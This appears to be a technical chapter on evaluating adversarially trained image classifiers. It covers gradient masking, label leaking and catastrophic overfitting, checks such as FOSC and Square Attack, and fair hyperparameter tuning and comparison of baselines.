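Lowering the learning rate during training seems to help at $\beta = 3$, where all three runs were regular. If the 70% rate from the earlier experiment still applied, three regular runs out of three would occur only 3% of the time. Lowering the rate did not help at $\beta = 1$, where all three runs were unstable.

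In the comparison of network widths on CIFAR-10, PGD slightly overrated large weights, but the distortion was under a point across weights from 6 to 18. In these CIFAR-100 results, the distortion between weights of 1 and 3 is about 18 points and in the opposite direction. So there is no simple correction, such as always choosing a weight somewhat below the one with the highest PGD accuracy.

### What goes wrong during training

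The attack that TRADES uses in training does not use the label. It perturbs the input to increase the KL term, which training then aims to reduce. Li and colleagues argue that the network can end up adapted to this particular attack, at a point where most gradient-based attacks can no longer change the logits much.

In one unstable run that they followed closely, the masking began at epoch 102, when the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy on the training images suddenly shrank. In some later epochs the gap even became negative. The network was classifying attacked images better than clean ones, so the attack was clearly failing.

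In several training steps of epoch 102, the gradient of the KL term became very large, while the gradient of the cross-entropy term stayed about the same. In those steps, the overall gradient pointed in a sharply different direction immediately after the update. The loss surface had become so uneven that a single step made the previous gradient useless.

The most direct evidence for this explanation is that the instability almost disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced the label-free attack with ordinary PGD and kept the rest of TRADES. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 20.0%, the same as in regular TRADES runs, but clean accuracy was three points lower.

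The unstable runs are concentrated at low weights on the KL term. This remains unexplained, because if the KL term causes the trouble, increasing its weight should make the trouble worse.

To smooth the loss, Li and colleagues also tried adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a popular addition to adversarial training that trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. All ten runs at $\beta = 3$ were unstable. They averaged 31.8% accuracy under PGD-10 and 16.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 24.4% and 20.1% for regular TRADES runs. Selecting by PGD-10 accuracy would therefore favor AWP by about seven points, even though it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about four.

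### Logit pairing

Li and colleagues suspected TRADES because its loss resembles that of adversarial logit pairing, an older method that had already failed in this way. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. It penalises the difference between a network's logits for a clean image and for the attacked version, using a weight that the developer tunes. The three researchers reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a PGD attack that pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class.

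Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the published network in the same threat model, with more PGD steps, and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues examined the whole family of methods in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. Two versions that take less compute, because they train without adversarial images, made the attacker's optimisation harder without making the network more robust. Adversarial logit pairing gave some robustness, especially together with ordinary adversarial training, but much less than the original paper had reported. They also found that the measured accuracy depended heavily on the PGD attack's settings.

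The resemblance is a good reason to test TRADES, but it does not show that the method is flawed. At $\beta = 6$, TRADES networks hold up well under AutoAttack, and nearly all the runs in the experiments above were regular.

### Two checks for masking

Li and colleagues used two measurements to detect unstable runs. The first asks whether the PGD attack had finished its work when it stopped. Let $x^k$ be the image after $k$ steps and $\ell$ the loss that the attack is trying to raise. The first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, is

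$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\; \nabla_x \ell(x^k) \big\rangle.$$

The angle brackets multiply two images pixel by pixel and add up the results. So FOSC is the most that the loss could still rise, if it were linear around $x^k$ and the attack could move once more to any allowed image. For the $\ell_\infty$ threat model, the maximum has a simple form:

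$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \varepsilon \,\|\nabla_x \ell(x^k)\|_1 - \big\langle x^k - x,\; \nabla_x \ell(x^k) \big\rangle.$$

Each pixel value contributes separately. It contributes nothing if the attack has moved it by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient $g_i$, and $2\varepsilon|g_i|$ if the attack has moved it by the full $\varepsilon$ in the opposite direction.

On a smooth loss, the gradient points in roughly the same direction at every step, so PGD pushes most pixel values to the correct limit and FOSC ends up near zero. On a jagged loss, the gradient at the last point conflicts in direction with the earlier ones, so many pixel values are on the wrong side and FOSC stays high. In the unstable run, FOSC jumped within a single epoch, while PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images barely moved. The agreement between gradient directions at different attack steps also changed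 sharply in that epoch.

FOSC needs hardly any extra computation, because PGD already computes nearly everything in the formula. But its value scales with the gradient, so a threshold that works for one architecture or loss may be wrong for another. FOSC is also zero whenever the gradient is zero, so a network with a completely flat loss passes the check even though PGD has no gradient to follow.

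The temperature in defensive distillation is a well-known example of a setting that flattens the loss in this way. In this method, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2015, one network produces class probabilities for the training images, and a second network learns to reproduce them. During training, both networks divide their logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. After training, the developer sets the temperature back to 1. Because the second network learned its logits with the division in place, they are now so large that its cross-entropy gradients round to zero.

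Distillation temperature looked like an excellent setting to tune against the attack that Papernot and colleagues used on images of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tried an attack that works directly on the logits. It succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. They found practically no relationship between temperatures from 1 to 100 and the size of the change needed to fool the network, so the entire benefit of a high temperature had come from defeating the first attack.

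The other check, comparing PGD with Square Attack, can detect both jagged and flat losses. The two accuracies differed by less than 0.2 points in the regular run above, but PGD-10 accuracy was 16.6 points higher than Square Attack accuracy in the unstable run. The eight-point threshold is well above ordinary variation, so a network with a gap of six or seven points would pass but still deserve suspicion.

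Square Attack also takes more computation. On 1,000 images, of which a quarter survive all 5,000 queries, it needs about as many passes through the network as one epoch of TRADES training. That is reasonable for the final network from each run, but scoring every epoch's checkpoint this way would roughly double the computation needed for training.

Neither check covers every kind of system. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews research on robustness testing, describes gradient masking as a still-evolving problem because no single procedure works across deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems.

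### Rejecting checkpoints

Li and colleagues use the first check when choosing a checkpoint. After every epoch, they measure PGD-10 accuracy and FOSC on the validation images. A new checkpoint replaces the current choice only if it has the highest PGD-10 accuracy so far and its FOSC is no higher than a fixed threshold. In a run where masking starts at epoch 102 and continues to the end, this rule would return the best checkpoint from the first 101 epochs.

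Li and colleagues combined the rule with a repair. Some unstable runs had recovered by themselves, and as they did, clean accuracy on the training images dipped briefly and FOSC fell almost to zero. They suspected that a difficult batch had caused an unusually large update, which pushed the network out of the jagged region. To imitate this, they added random noise to the images in the next ten batches whenever FOSC exceeded the threshold.

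| Runs at $\beta = 3$ | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.4 | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| Unstable | 54.2 | 27.6 | 12.9 |
| Same seeds as the unstable runs, with the rule and noise | 52.9 | 24.5 | 20.0 |

The repaired runs are about as good as the regular ones. But their PGD-10 accuracy is three points lower than before the repair, and their clean accuracy is lower too. A developer who tuned the rule like any other setting, by comparing PGD-10 accuracy with and without it, would turn it off.

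Li and colleagues give no number for the threshold, so anyone using the rule has to set one. A sensible way is to record FOSC in a few runs confirmed healthy with Square Attack, and to reject any checkpoint whose value is far outside their range. The developer should fix the threshold before comparing candidates. It is also wise to run Square Attack on the winner even if it passed the FOSC check, because a search over hundreds of candidates may turn up a kind of masking that FOSC does not detect.

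### Label leaking

Masking is even easier to produce when the training attack takes a single step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained ImageNet classifiers on FGSM examples. One of them correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had changed by up to 8/255.

They called the cause label leaking. FGSM calculates its change to the image from the true label in a single step, so the change follows a simple, predictable pattern that the network can learn to recognise and use to work out the label. They counted an image's label as leaked if the network classified the image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not. The effect disappeared with multi-step attacks and with attacks that do not need the label.

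Label leaking can mislead someone who is choosing a training method. Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on several one-step attacks and scored most of them under FGSM. At 8/255, the network trained on FGSM had 85.3% accuracy. The networks trained on the two attacks they recommended, which push images towards a random class or the least likely class, had 76.5% and 76.2%. Ranking by FGSM accuracy would have selected FGSM training, although that network had the lowest clean accuracy in the comparison.

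The recommended methods did not give much robustness either, by today's standards. A network trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely class had 74.5% accuracy under that attack at 8/255. When the attack took many small steps, accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network without adversarial training.

The paper provides a test that takes no extra work. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack can never be higher than clean accuracy. If the measured accuracy is higher under attack, something is wrong with the attack. Accuracy was also higher under attack on the training images in Li and colleagues' unstable run. The test catches only severe cases, though. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older classifier of handwritten digits and found that it leaked labels too, for up to 79 of 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed, because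 the attack caused many more errors than the leaked labels prevented.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also fail abruptly. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, PGD accuracy falls to zero within a few epochs while FGSM accuracy rises rapidly (*SORA*, 2026). Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 at several perturbation limits in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*. The table shows their results, averaged over three seeds, for plain FGSM training and for N-FGSM, which adds strong random noise to the image before the attack step.

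| Limit | FGSM: clean (%) | FGSM: AutoAttack (%) | N-FGSM: clean (%) | N-FGSM: AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8 | 74.7 | 89.3 | 73.1 |
| 4/255 | 87.9 | 61.6 | 86.3 | 59.8 |
| 8/255 | 84.9 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 41.7 |
| 12/255 | 80.2 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 30.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.6 | 0.0 | 52.9 | 22.5 |

Plain FGSM training is better than N-FGSM on both measures up to 4/255. At 8/255 its clean accuracy is still ten points higher, but AutoAttack succeeds on every image. A developer who compares the two methods at 4/255 to save time, then trains with the better one at 8/255, gets a network with no robustness.

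Whether the collapse occurs can also depend on the run. For FGSM with a random starting point, Mehouachi and Jabari report 35.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 in one table and 0.0% under a 50-step PGD attack in another. Clean accuracy also differs between the tables, so the two figures probably come from different sets of training runs, only one of which collapsed.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* shows how quickly this happens. In an FGSM run on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The researcher repeated the training, saving the weights much more often, and found that most of the drop took only 75 batches. During the collapse, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86%, so a developer who chose checkpoints by PGD-3 instead of PGD-10 would have preferred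 the collapsed network.

The paper also tracked the cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. The similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse. Scores taken once per epoch did not reliably predict the collapse.

### When PGD-10 misses the collapse

In a sudden collapse like this one, choosing the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy works well because it returns the weights from before the drop. The same paper describes two failures where this did not work, both from a one-step method that penalises differences between clean and adversarial logits, much as logit pairing did. Without further safeguards, two of the method's four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, finishing with about 92% clean accuracy and 7.5% under AutoAttack, compared with about 80% and 50% for healthy runs.

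In the first failure, the selected checkpoint's PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images was 43.2%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was only 7.5%. The cosine between the two attack directions was 0.055. Multiplying the selection score by this cosine reduces it to about 2%, while a healthy checkpoint keeps most of its score, so selecting by the corrected score rules out the collapsed network with almost no downside.

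The other checkpoint had 59.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 and a healthy cosine of 0.854, but only 25.6% test accuracy under PGD-50. The paper concludes that the network had memorised the validation distribution and that no measurement on validation images could have revealed the problem. The evidence does not establish this, because the validation and test images come from the same source and the comparison changes both the images and the attack. A simpler explanation is that the network resisted ten PGD steps but not fifty. Running PGD-50 or Square Attack on the validation images would show which explanation is right.

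This network's test-set scores were also a warning sign, and an easier one to check. Its clean accuracy was 92.6%, some 12 points higher than in the healthy runs of the same method, and its PGD-10 score was higher than any of theirs. Adversarial training usually improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. When one candidate is far ahead of similar ones on both, masking is a more likely explanation than a real improvement. Li and colleagues' unstable runs show a weaker form of the same pattern.

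The paper's remedy is to keep a running average of the weights and return to it whenever PGD-10 validation accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. Four runs with this safeguard finished between 50.2% and 50.6% under AutoAttack. The safeguard relies on a drop in PGD-10 accuracy, so it would not respond to the second kind of failure, a limitation noted in the paper.

### Smaller distortions

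Most masking is less dramatic and harder to notice. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained the same network with over twenty methods, most of them one-step, and chose every checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, they obtained these averages for two of the methods:

| Method | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-50 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 84.8 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 38.3 |
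| ZeroGrad | 75.9 | 51.6 | 51.1 | 45.9 |

SSAT is ahead on the first three measures and more than seven points behind on the last. Using five times as many PGD steps does not change which method is ahead, so the problem is the kind of attack.

Averages can also hide a collapsed run. The method ELLE averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Those figures fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. The three runs looked much more alike under PGD-10, where the standard deviation was only 3.5 points.

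A setting can also gradually widen the gap between the two scores. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou et al., 2026) starts from PGD training with AWP and computes three gradients for each batch, one from clean images, one from attacked images, and one from attacked images with perturbed weights. It tries a small step along each gradient, measures the effect on the attacked images, and uses the results to combine the gradients. A radius $R$ limits how far the combination can depart from weighting the three equally. If $R$ is large enough, the method can subtract the clean gradient instead of adding it.

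| Setting | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP alone | 82.6 | 56.5 | 51.1 |
| $R = 0.8$ | 83.8 | 56.5 | 51.3 |
| $R = 1.0$ | 81.2 | 59.0 | 50.7 |
| $R = 1.2$ | 79.8 | 59.2 | 50.0 |

On CIFAR-10, selecting by PGD-20 accuracy gives $R = 1.2$, while selecting by AutoAttack accuracy gives $R = 0.8$. Raising the radius from 0.8 to 1.2 increases accuracy by 2.7 points under PGD-20 but lowers it by 1.3 points under AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their objective depends on the attack. Each update is evaluated by its effect on images from a PGD attack, so a larger radius gives the method more freedom to adapt to that attack specifically.

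The two attacks sometimes lead to the same choice of setting. On CIFAR-100, accuracy is highest at $R = 1.0$ under both. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues tried $\beta$ values of 3, 6 and 9, and accuracy rose with $\beta$ under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack.

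## Designing the grid and tuning the baselines equally

The best $\beta$ in Ye and colleagues' TRADES runs was 9, the largest value in the grid. A value of 12 might have done better, so their result gives only a lower limit on what a well-tuned TRADES can achieve.

This is a problem if someone then uses the result as a baseline, the score of an older method that a new one has to beat. The new method may win because it is better, or because its developer searched harder for good settings. Clean data and a strong attack do not help determine which.

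### When the grid decides the winner

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, reversed the result of a comparison by changing only the grid. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text with two optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. Both optimisers carry part of each update into the next, but Nesterov momentum computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights, while heavy ball computes it at the current weights. They ran each optimiser ten times with each of two grids.

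| Learning rates in the grid | Better optimiser |
|---|---|
| 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | Nesterov |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | Heavy ball |

The fine grid contains every value in the coarse one, so apart from random variation between runs, neither optimiser can do worse with it. Nesterov must have gained more from the five extra values. A researcher who used only the coarse grid could not have known this, and further runs at the same four learning rates would have made heavy ball's win look more certain.

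Leaving a setting out of the grid can have the same effect. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients plus a constant, which is normally tiny. An influential earlier paper tuned Adam's learning rate but not this constant, and found that Adam was less accurate on CIFAR-10 than simpler optimisers. Cooper and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they also tuned the constant, all the optimisers did about equally well. They had expected this, because when the constant is huge, the gradient sizes barely affect the divisor and Adam behaves like heavy ball. The spread over five runs was small enough to support either conclusion, so a significance test would not have revealed the problem.

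### A definition of deception, and a defence

Cooper and colleagues then asked when a conclusion is safe from this kind of reversal. They used modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. Ordinary statistics is not much help here because researchers do not draw their grids from any known probability distribution.

They imagine a demon who wants to mislead a reader. The demon can run searches with any allowed ranges and seeds, delete the records it dislikes and show the reader the rest. Let $p$ be a claim such as "Nesterov beats heavy ball", and write $\mathcal{B}p$ if the reader concludes $p$ from the records. $\Diamond_t$ means that the demon has a strategy that is certain to bring something about in an expected time of at most $t$. A way of drawing conclusions is then non-deceptive if, for every claim $p$,

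$$\neg\big(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \,\wedge\, \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p\big).$$

The demon must not be able to choose whether the reader believes $p$ or its opposite. The two learning-rate grids fail this condition. The demon is a worst case, but an honest researcher can also pick the coarse grid out of habit.

The defence is a more sceptical reader. If $\mathcal{B}_n$ stands for what an ordinary reader concludes, the sceptic concludes

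$$\mathcal{B}_* p \;\equiv\; \mathcal{B}_n p \,\wedge\, \neg\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}_n \neg p.$$

So the sceptic accepts $p$ only if the records support it and no search within time $t$ could have supported the opposite. The demon cannot deceive the sceptic. If it could make the sceptic believe $p$, it cannot make the ordinary reader believe $\neg p$. The sceptic believes only what the ordinary reader would, so the demon cannot make the sceptic believe $\neg p$ either.

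Nobody can check every possible search, so Cooper and colleagues also give a practical version. It uses random search, which draws each setting at random from a stated range:

1. Train with $K \times R$ randomly drawn settings.
2. Split the results into $R$ groups of $K$.
3. Draw a conclusion from each group separately, as an ordinary reader would.
4. Accept the conclusion only if all $R$ groups agree.

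They prove that this is non-deceptive if

$$R \ge \sqrt{\frac{t\,e^{\gamma K}}{K}}.$$

When the researcher switches from one allowed search distribution to another, the probability of drawing a setting from any given region can grow by a factor of at most $e^{\gamma}$. Suppose that $K$ is 10 and the demon can do 1,000 training runs. If switching changes probabilities by at most 10%, 17 groups, or 170 runs, are enough for the defence. If switching can double them, the defence takes 320 groups, or 3,200 runs.

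The theorem also does not cover the Adam example. A search that never tries a large constant and one that does differ by an unlimited factor, so no finite $\gamma$ applies. The defence works for disagreements about how to sample an agreed range, but the researcher still has to choose that range. Cooper and colleagues advise moving its limits until it includes values at which performance gets worse.

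They did this for Adam's constant and then compared the optimisers again, using 200 random-search records for each and a looser rule than unanimity. They drew 11 records 10,000 times and took the majority verdict each time. The verdict was "SGD beats Adam" in 21% of the draws (SGD is plain gradient descent on small batches) and "heavy ball beats Adam" in 17%. A reader who requires 75% agreement would reject both claims, and one who requires 90% would neither accept nor reject them.

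### Basic settings can matter more than the method

Adversarial training has its own version of the Adam problem. Plain PGD training with early stopping had matched most of the published improvements on it. This puzzled Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), so in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* they compared the settings that different papers had used. Of the 21 CIFAR-10 methods they list, nine used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs.

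The TRADES code and Rice and colleagues' code differed in weight decay, in how they initialised the training attack, and in batch-normalisation mode. Pang and colleagues found that two such sets of settings could produce robust accuracies about 5 points apart, a difference as large as the gains reported for many new methods.

Weight decay mattered most. The table shows plain PGD training of a large network.

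| Weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes with weight decay, so a reader cannot use it to spot a baseline with a poorly chosen value. A developer who tunes only on clean images would miss the problem too.

Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network by their mean and variance. In "train" mode it takes these from the current batch, and in "eval" mode from a running average. Using eval mode while generating the training attacks raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on six architectures and changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 0.4 points in either direction. Pang and colleagues recommend eval mode because in train mode every intermediate step of the attack updates the running average that the finished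 network uses.

For CIFAR-10, they also recommend a batch size of 128, SGD with momentum, a weight decay of 0.0005 and an architecture with residual connections (shortcuts that skip layers). With the new weight decay, TRADES outscored every model on the AutoAttack leaderboard at the time.

Pang and colleagues' figures can also show how much unequal tuning distorts a comparison. This table combines their AutoAttack results for PGD training and TRADES with the same architecture, perturbation limit and batch-normalisation mode.

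| PGD weight decay | TRADES weight decay | PGD (%) | TRADES (%) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 48.72 | 50.94 | TRADES, by 2.2 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 52.19 | 53.83 | TRADES, by 1.6 |
| 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 48.72 | 53.83 | TRADES, by 5.1 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 52.19 | 50.94 | PGD, by 1.3 |

Each method can win if it is the only one with a good weight decay. With equal weight decay, TRADES leads by about two points, though Pang and colleagues report one figure per setting and no spread over seeds.

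However, giving both methods identical settings is not always fair, because the best value of one setting often depends on another. On the same architecture, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 lowered PGD-10 accuracy by 6.4 points when the learning rate stayed the same, but by only 1.1 points when the learning rate rose in proportion. Some activation functions needed a tenth of the standard weight decay to work well. So if a new method changes the loss or the architecture, the developer should tune the basic settings separately for each method.

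### Certified training still needs fair tuning

Certified training allows hyperparameters to be selected without an attack. It produces networks for which a program can prove that no allowed change to a given image alters the network's decision. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a proof. It is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, so gradient masking cannot inflate it.

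The simplest modern method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which works out the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny network computes $2 - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and the attacker can set both inputs anywhere between −1 and 1. The sum then lies between −2 and 2, the maximum between 0 and 2, and the output between 0 and 2. IBP trains the network to keep the loss low over the whole output range. The ranges are wider than necessary, especially in deep networks, so newer methods mix IBP with PGD to estimate the worst case more closely.

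For *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained IBP and its successors in one codebase, tuning each method's settings and using the same verification program for all of them. The table compares IBP with the best of four newer methods, as published and after retuning. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

| Dataset and limit | IBP, published (%) | Best newer, published (%) | Lead | IBP, retuned (%) | Best newer, retuned (%) | Lead |
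|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.39 | 0.44 | 98.26 | 98.52 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.62 | 0.52 | 93.80 | 93.95 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 | 63.24 | 10.39 | 55.99 | 64.41 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.44 | 0.47 | 35.28 | 35.41 | 0.13 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 | 26.09 | 8.22 | 19.82 | 27.73 | 7.91 |

On MNIST at 0.3, IBP's certified error was 8.15% higher than the best newer method's in the published results, but only 2.48% higher after retuning. The newer methods' lead over IBP also shrank by about 70% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Both leads were small to begin with. Where the newer methods had led by eight to ten points, they kept most of that lead after retuning.

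Tuning seems to account for most of IBP's improvement on MNIST at 0.3. With the published settings, the new code gave 93.18%, compared with 93.10% in the literature, and tuning raised this to 93.80%. Mao and colleagues warn that nobody can separate the effects of the code and the tuning exactly. One reason is that each published figure is the best of three seeds.

Even without an attack gap, the retuned scores contain some selection bias. Mao and colleagues used one fixed seed for their main results and also reported averages over three seeds. The main result is higher than the average in 23 of 30 combinations of method and dataset, when chance alone would give about 15. The mean difference is only 0.13 points, but some methods lead others by no more than that. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the three-seed averages changes which newer method is best and increases the best one's lead over IBP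 from 0.13 to 0.33 points. On MNIST at 0.3, the averages reduce the lead to 0.08 points, which is less than the variation between seeds.

### Faults to look for in a results table

This invented table contains five common faults. The developer reports a gain of 1.2 points.

| Method | Loss weight | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6 (published default) | 50.1 |
| New method | 1 | 48.7 |
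| New method | 2 | 50.9 |
| New method | 4 | 51.0 |
| New method | 8 | 51.1 |
| New method | 10 | 51.0 |
| New method | 12 | 51.3 |

The new method was trained at six hyperparameter settings and the baseline only at its default. If all seven networks were equally good and their scores had independent noise of half a point, the best of the six would still lead the baseline by 0.6 points on average.

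A milder version is to use each baseline's best published settings, as *SORA* does in its main comparison of fast training methods. *SORA* also keeps its own settings fixed across all datasets and architectures. This comparison is a reasonable test of which method works without tuning, as the paper argues fast methods should. It is weaker evidence about which method is best after tuning, because other researchers chose the baselines' settings for other experiments.

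**An optimum at the edge.** The best weight is the largest one in the grid, so the true optimum may lie outside it. Careful work can have this fault too. When Mao and colleagues tuned the strongest certified method on Tiny-ImageNet, the values they chose for all three loss coefficients were at the edge of their search ranges. The method's 27.73% may therefore be an underestimate. When a baseline is underestimated in this way, the new method's gain looks bigger.

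The weights double up to 8 and then rise in steps of 2, which suggests that the developer saw a good score at 8 and added two more values. Extending a grid is right when the best value lies at its edge, but the developer should set the rule beforehand and apply it to the baseline as well. Otherwise, only the new method may get a range that suits it, which is a greater danger than the selection bias from a few extra candidates. Going from 25 to 30 candidates raises the expected maximum of the noise only from 1.97 to 2.04 standard deviations.

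Each cell is run with one seed, and the table has no column for the spread between runs. Some papers give an error bar that covers only the choice of test images, not the variation between seeds.

All the weights from 2 to 12 score within 0.4 points of each other, so singling out 12 mistakes a plateau for a peak. The sensible conclusion is that any weight in this range will do, which is also more useful to the next person than a recommendation to use 12.

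A real example comes from Pang and colleagues' results for label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class. For their smaller network, AutoAttack accuracy was 49.20% with a smoothing of 0.2, 49.24% with 0.3 and 48.83% with 0.4, and they cite the drop from 0.3 to 0.4 as a sign that too much smoothing reduces robustness. But if two networks differ on 10% of the images, a gap of 0.4 points is only 1.3 standard errors, even before counting the variation between seeds. On their larger network, the best value was 0.4 under PGD-10 but 0.2 under AutoAttack. They sensibly recommend a range, 0.1 to 0.2.

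Where robustness plateaus across several hyperparameter values, the developer can choose among them by another criterion. When Mao and colleagues tuned a penalty on IBP's weights for Tiny-ImageNet, three values gave certified accuracies within 0.02 points of each other, and the team used the one with the highest clean accuracy.

### Robustness at a fixed cost in clean accuracy

A developer who tunes for robust accuracy alone can end up with a network that is too inaccurate to use. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) tuned the share of each training batch to replace with attacked images and the perturbation limit of the training attack. They trained 50 combinations of these settings ten times each and found that robustness on SVHN had several separate peaks, so tuning one setting at a time could get stuck on a lower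 peak.

They then searched for the most robust network within a budget $b$ for lost clean accuracy. If $A_0$ is the clean accuracy after ordinary training and $A(h)$ is that of candidate $h$, the search considers only candidates with

$$A(h) > A_0 - b.$$

| Dataset | Budget (points) | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 98.0 | 92.7 |
| SVHN | None | 70.9 | 40.0 |
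| SVHN | 14 | 85.6 | 38.3 |

On SVHN, the budget raised clean accuracy by 14.7 points and lowered robustness by 1.7 points. Duesterwald and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation images, so the figures are not biased by tuning on the test set.

However, the budget can itself decide which method wins. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, retuning one older method on CIFAR-10 raised its certified accuracy from 53.97% to 57.11% but lowered its clean accuracy from 71.52% to 67.60%. Anyone who needs at least 70% clean accuracy would prefer the old version. It is safer to compare the whole trade-off curve, which gives the best robust score $S$ for each minimum clean accuracy $c$:

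$$C(c) = \max_{h:\,A(h)\ge c} S(h).$$

If one method's curve is higher everywhere, that method is better at every budget. If the curves cross, each method suits some users, and the developer cannot make one the overall winner by picking a favorable budget afterwards. Drawing the curve usually requires no extra training, since the search has already produced the networks.

Each point on the curve is still the best of several candidates. As the minimum clean accuracy falls, more candidates qualify, so selection bias tends to be larger where the minimum is low.

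The curve also has to be measured with a strong attack. Pang and colleagues tried ending the training attack early, which raised clean accuracy by three to four points. PGD-10 accuracy fell by less than one point, so robustness seemed almost unchanged, but AutoAttack accuracy fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points.

### Equal budgets and tuning curves

The simplest way to treat two methods equally is to give each the same number of training runs. If one needs much less computation per run, a developer can instead give both the same total computation. FGSM training takes about a quarter as long as PGD-7 training, so a developer could compare 100 FGSM runs with 25 PGD-7 runs. Neither rule is perfectly fair. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, point out that people already know good ranges for popular methods, and nobody can count the past experiments behind that knowledge.

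If the tuning budgets have to differ, a win for the method with the smaller budget can still be conclusive, because more tuning would only help it. If the other method wins, the reason could be either the method or its larger budget.

Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting the expected best validation score for every number of trials, instead of only the score of the final winner. A developer can estimate this tuning curve from one random search, without further training. Sort the $N$ scores from lowest to highest as $v_1, \dots, v_N$. The expected best of $n$ trials is then approximately

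$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn with replacement. Suppose five trials of method A score 44, 46, 47, 49 and 50, and five of method B score 38, 43, 48, 50 and 52. With one trial, the expected score is 47.2 for A and 46.2 for B. With three trials, the expected best score is 49.0 for A and 50.2 for B. A is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only one trial, but B is better for someone who can run three.

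Dodge and colleagues found in experiments that the best method can change with the tuning budget. A simple statistical model classified the sentiment of film reviews better than a neural network when each had up to about 10 trials, but worse when each had more. Among three ways to use pretrained word representations, the best one changed as the budget grew from two hours to ten days.

Tuning curves can be misleading when they come from too few trials. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) took search results from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) and drew two samples of 25 trials per model. The tuning curves showed one model overtaking the other in only one of the two samples.

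Lourie and colleagues therefore add a confidence band around the curve. They first calculate a band for the chance that a single trial scores at most a given value, then raise its edges to the power $k$ to get the band for the best of $k$ trials. This does not require the scores to follow a normal distribution, which is useful when a few candidates have masked gradients. As a rough guide, they call the evidence strong if the two methods' bands are separate over a substantial part of the curve, and weak if only one band excludes the other method's estimate.

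For adversarial training, the scores should come from a strong attack. With a weak attack, the curve may rise with more trials only because the search finds networks with larger attack gaps.

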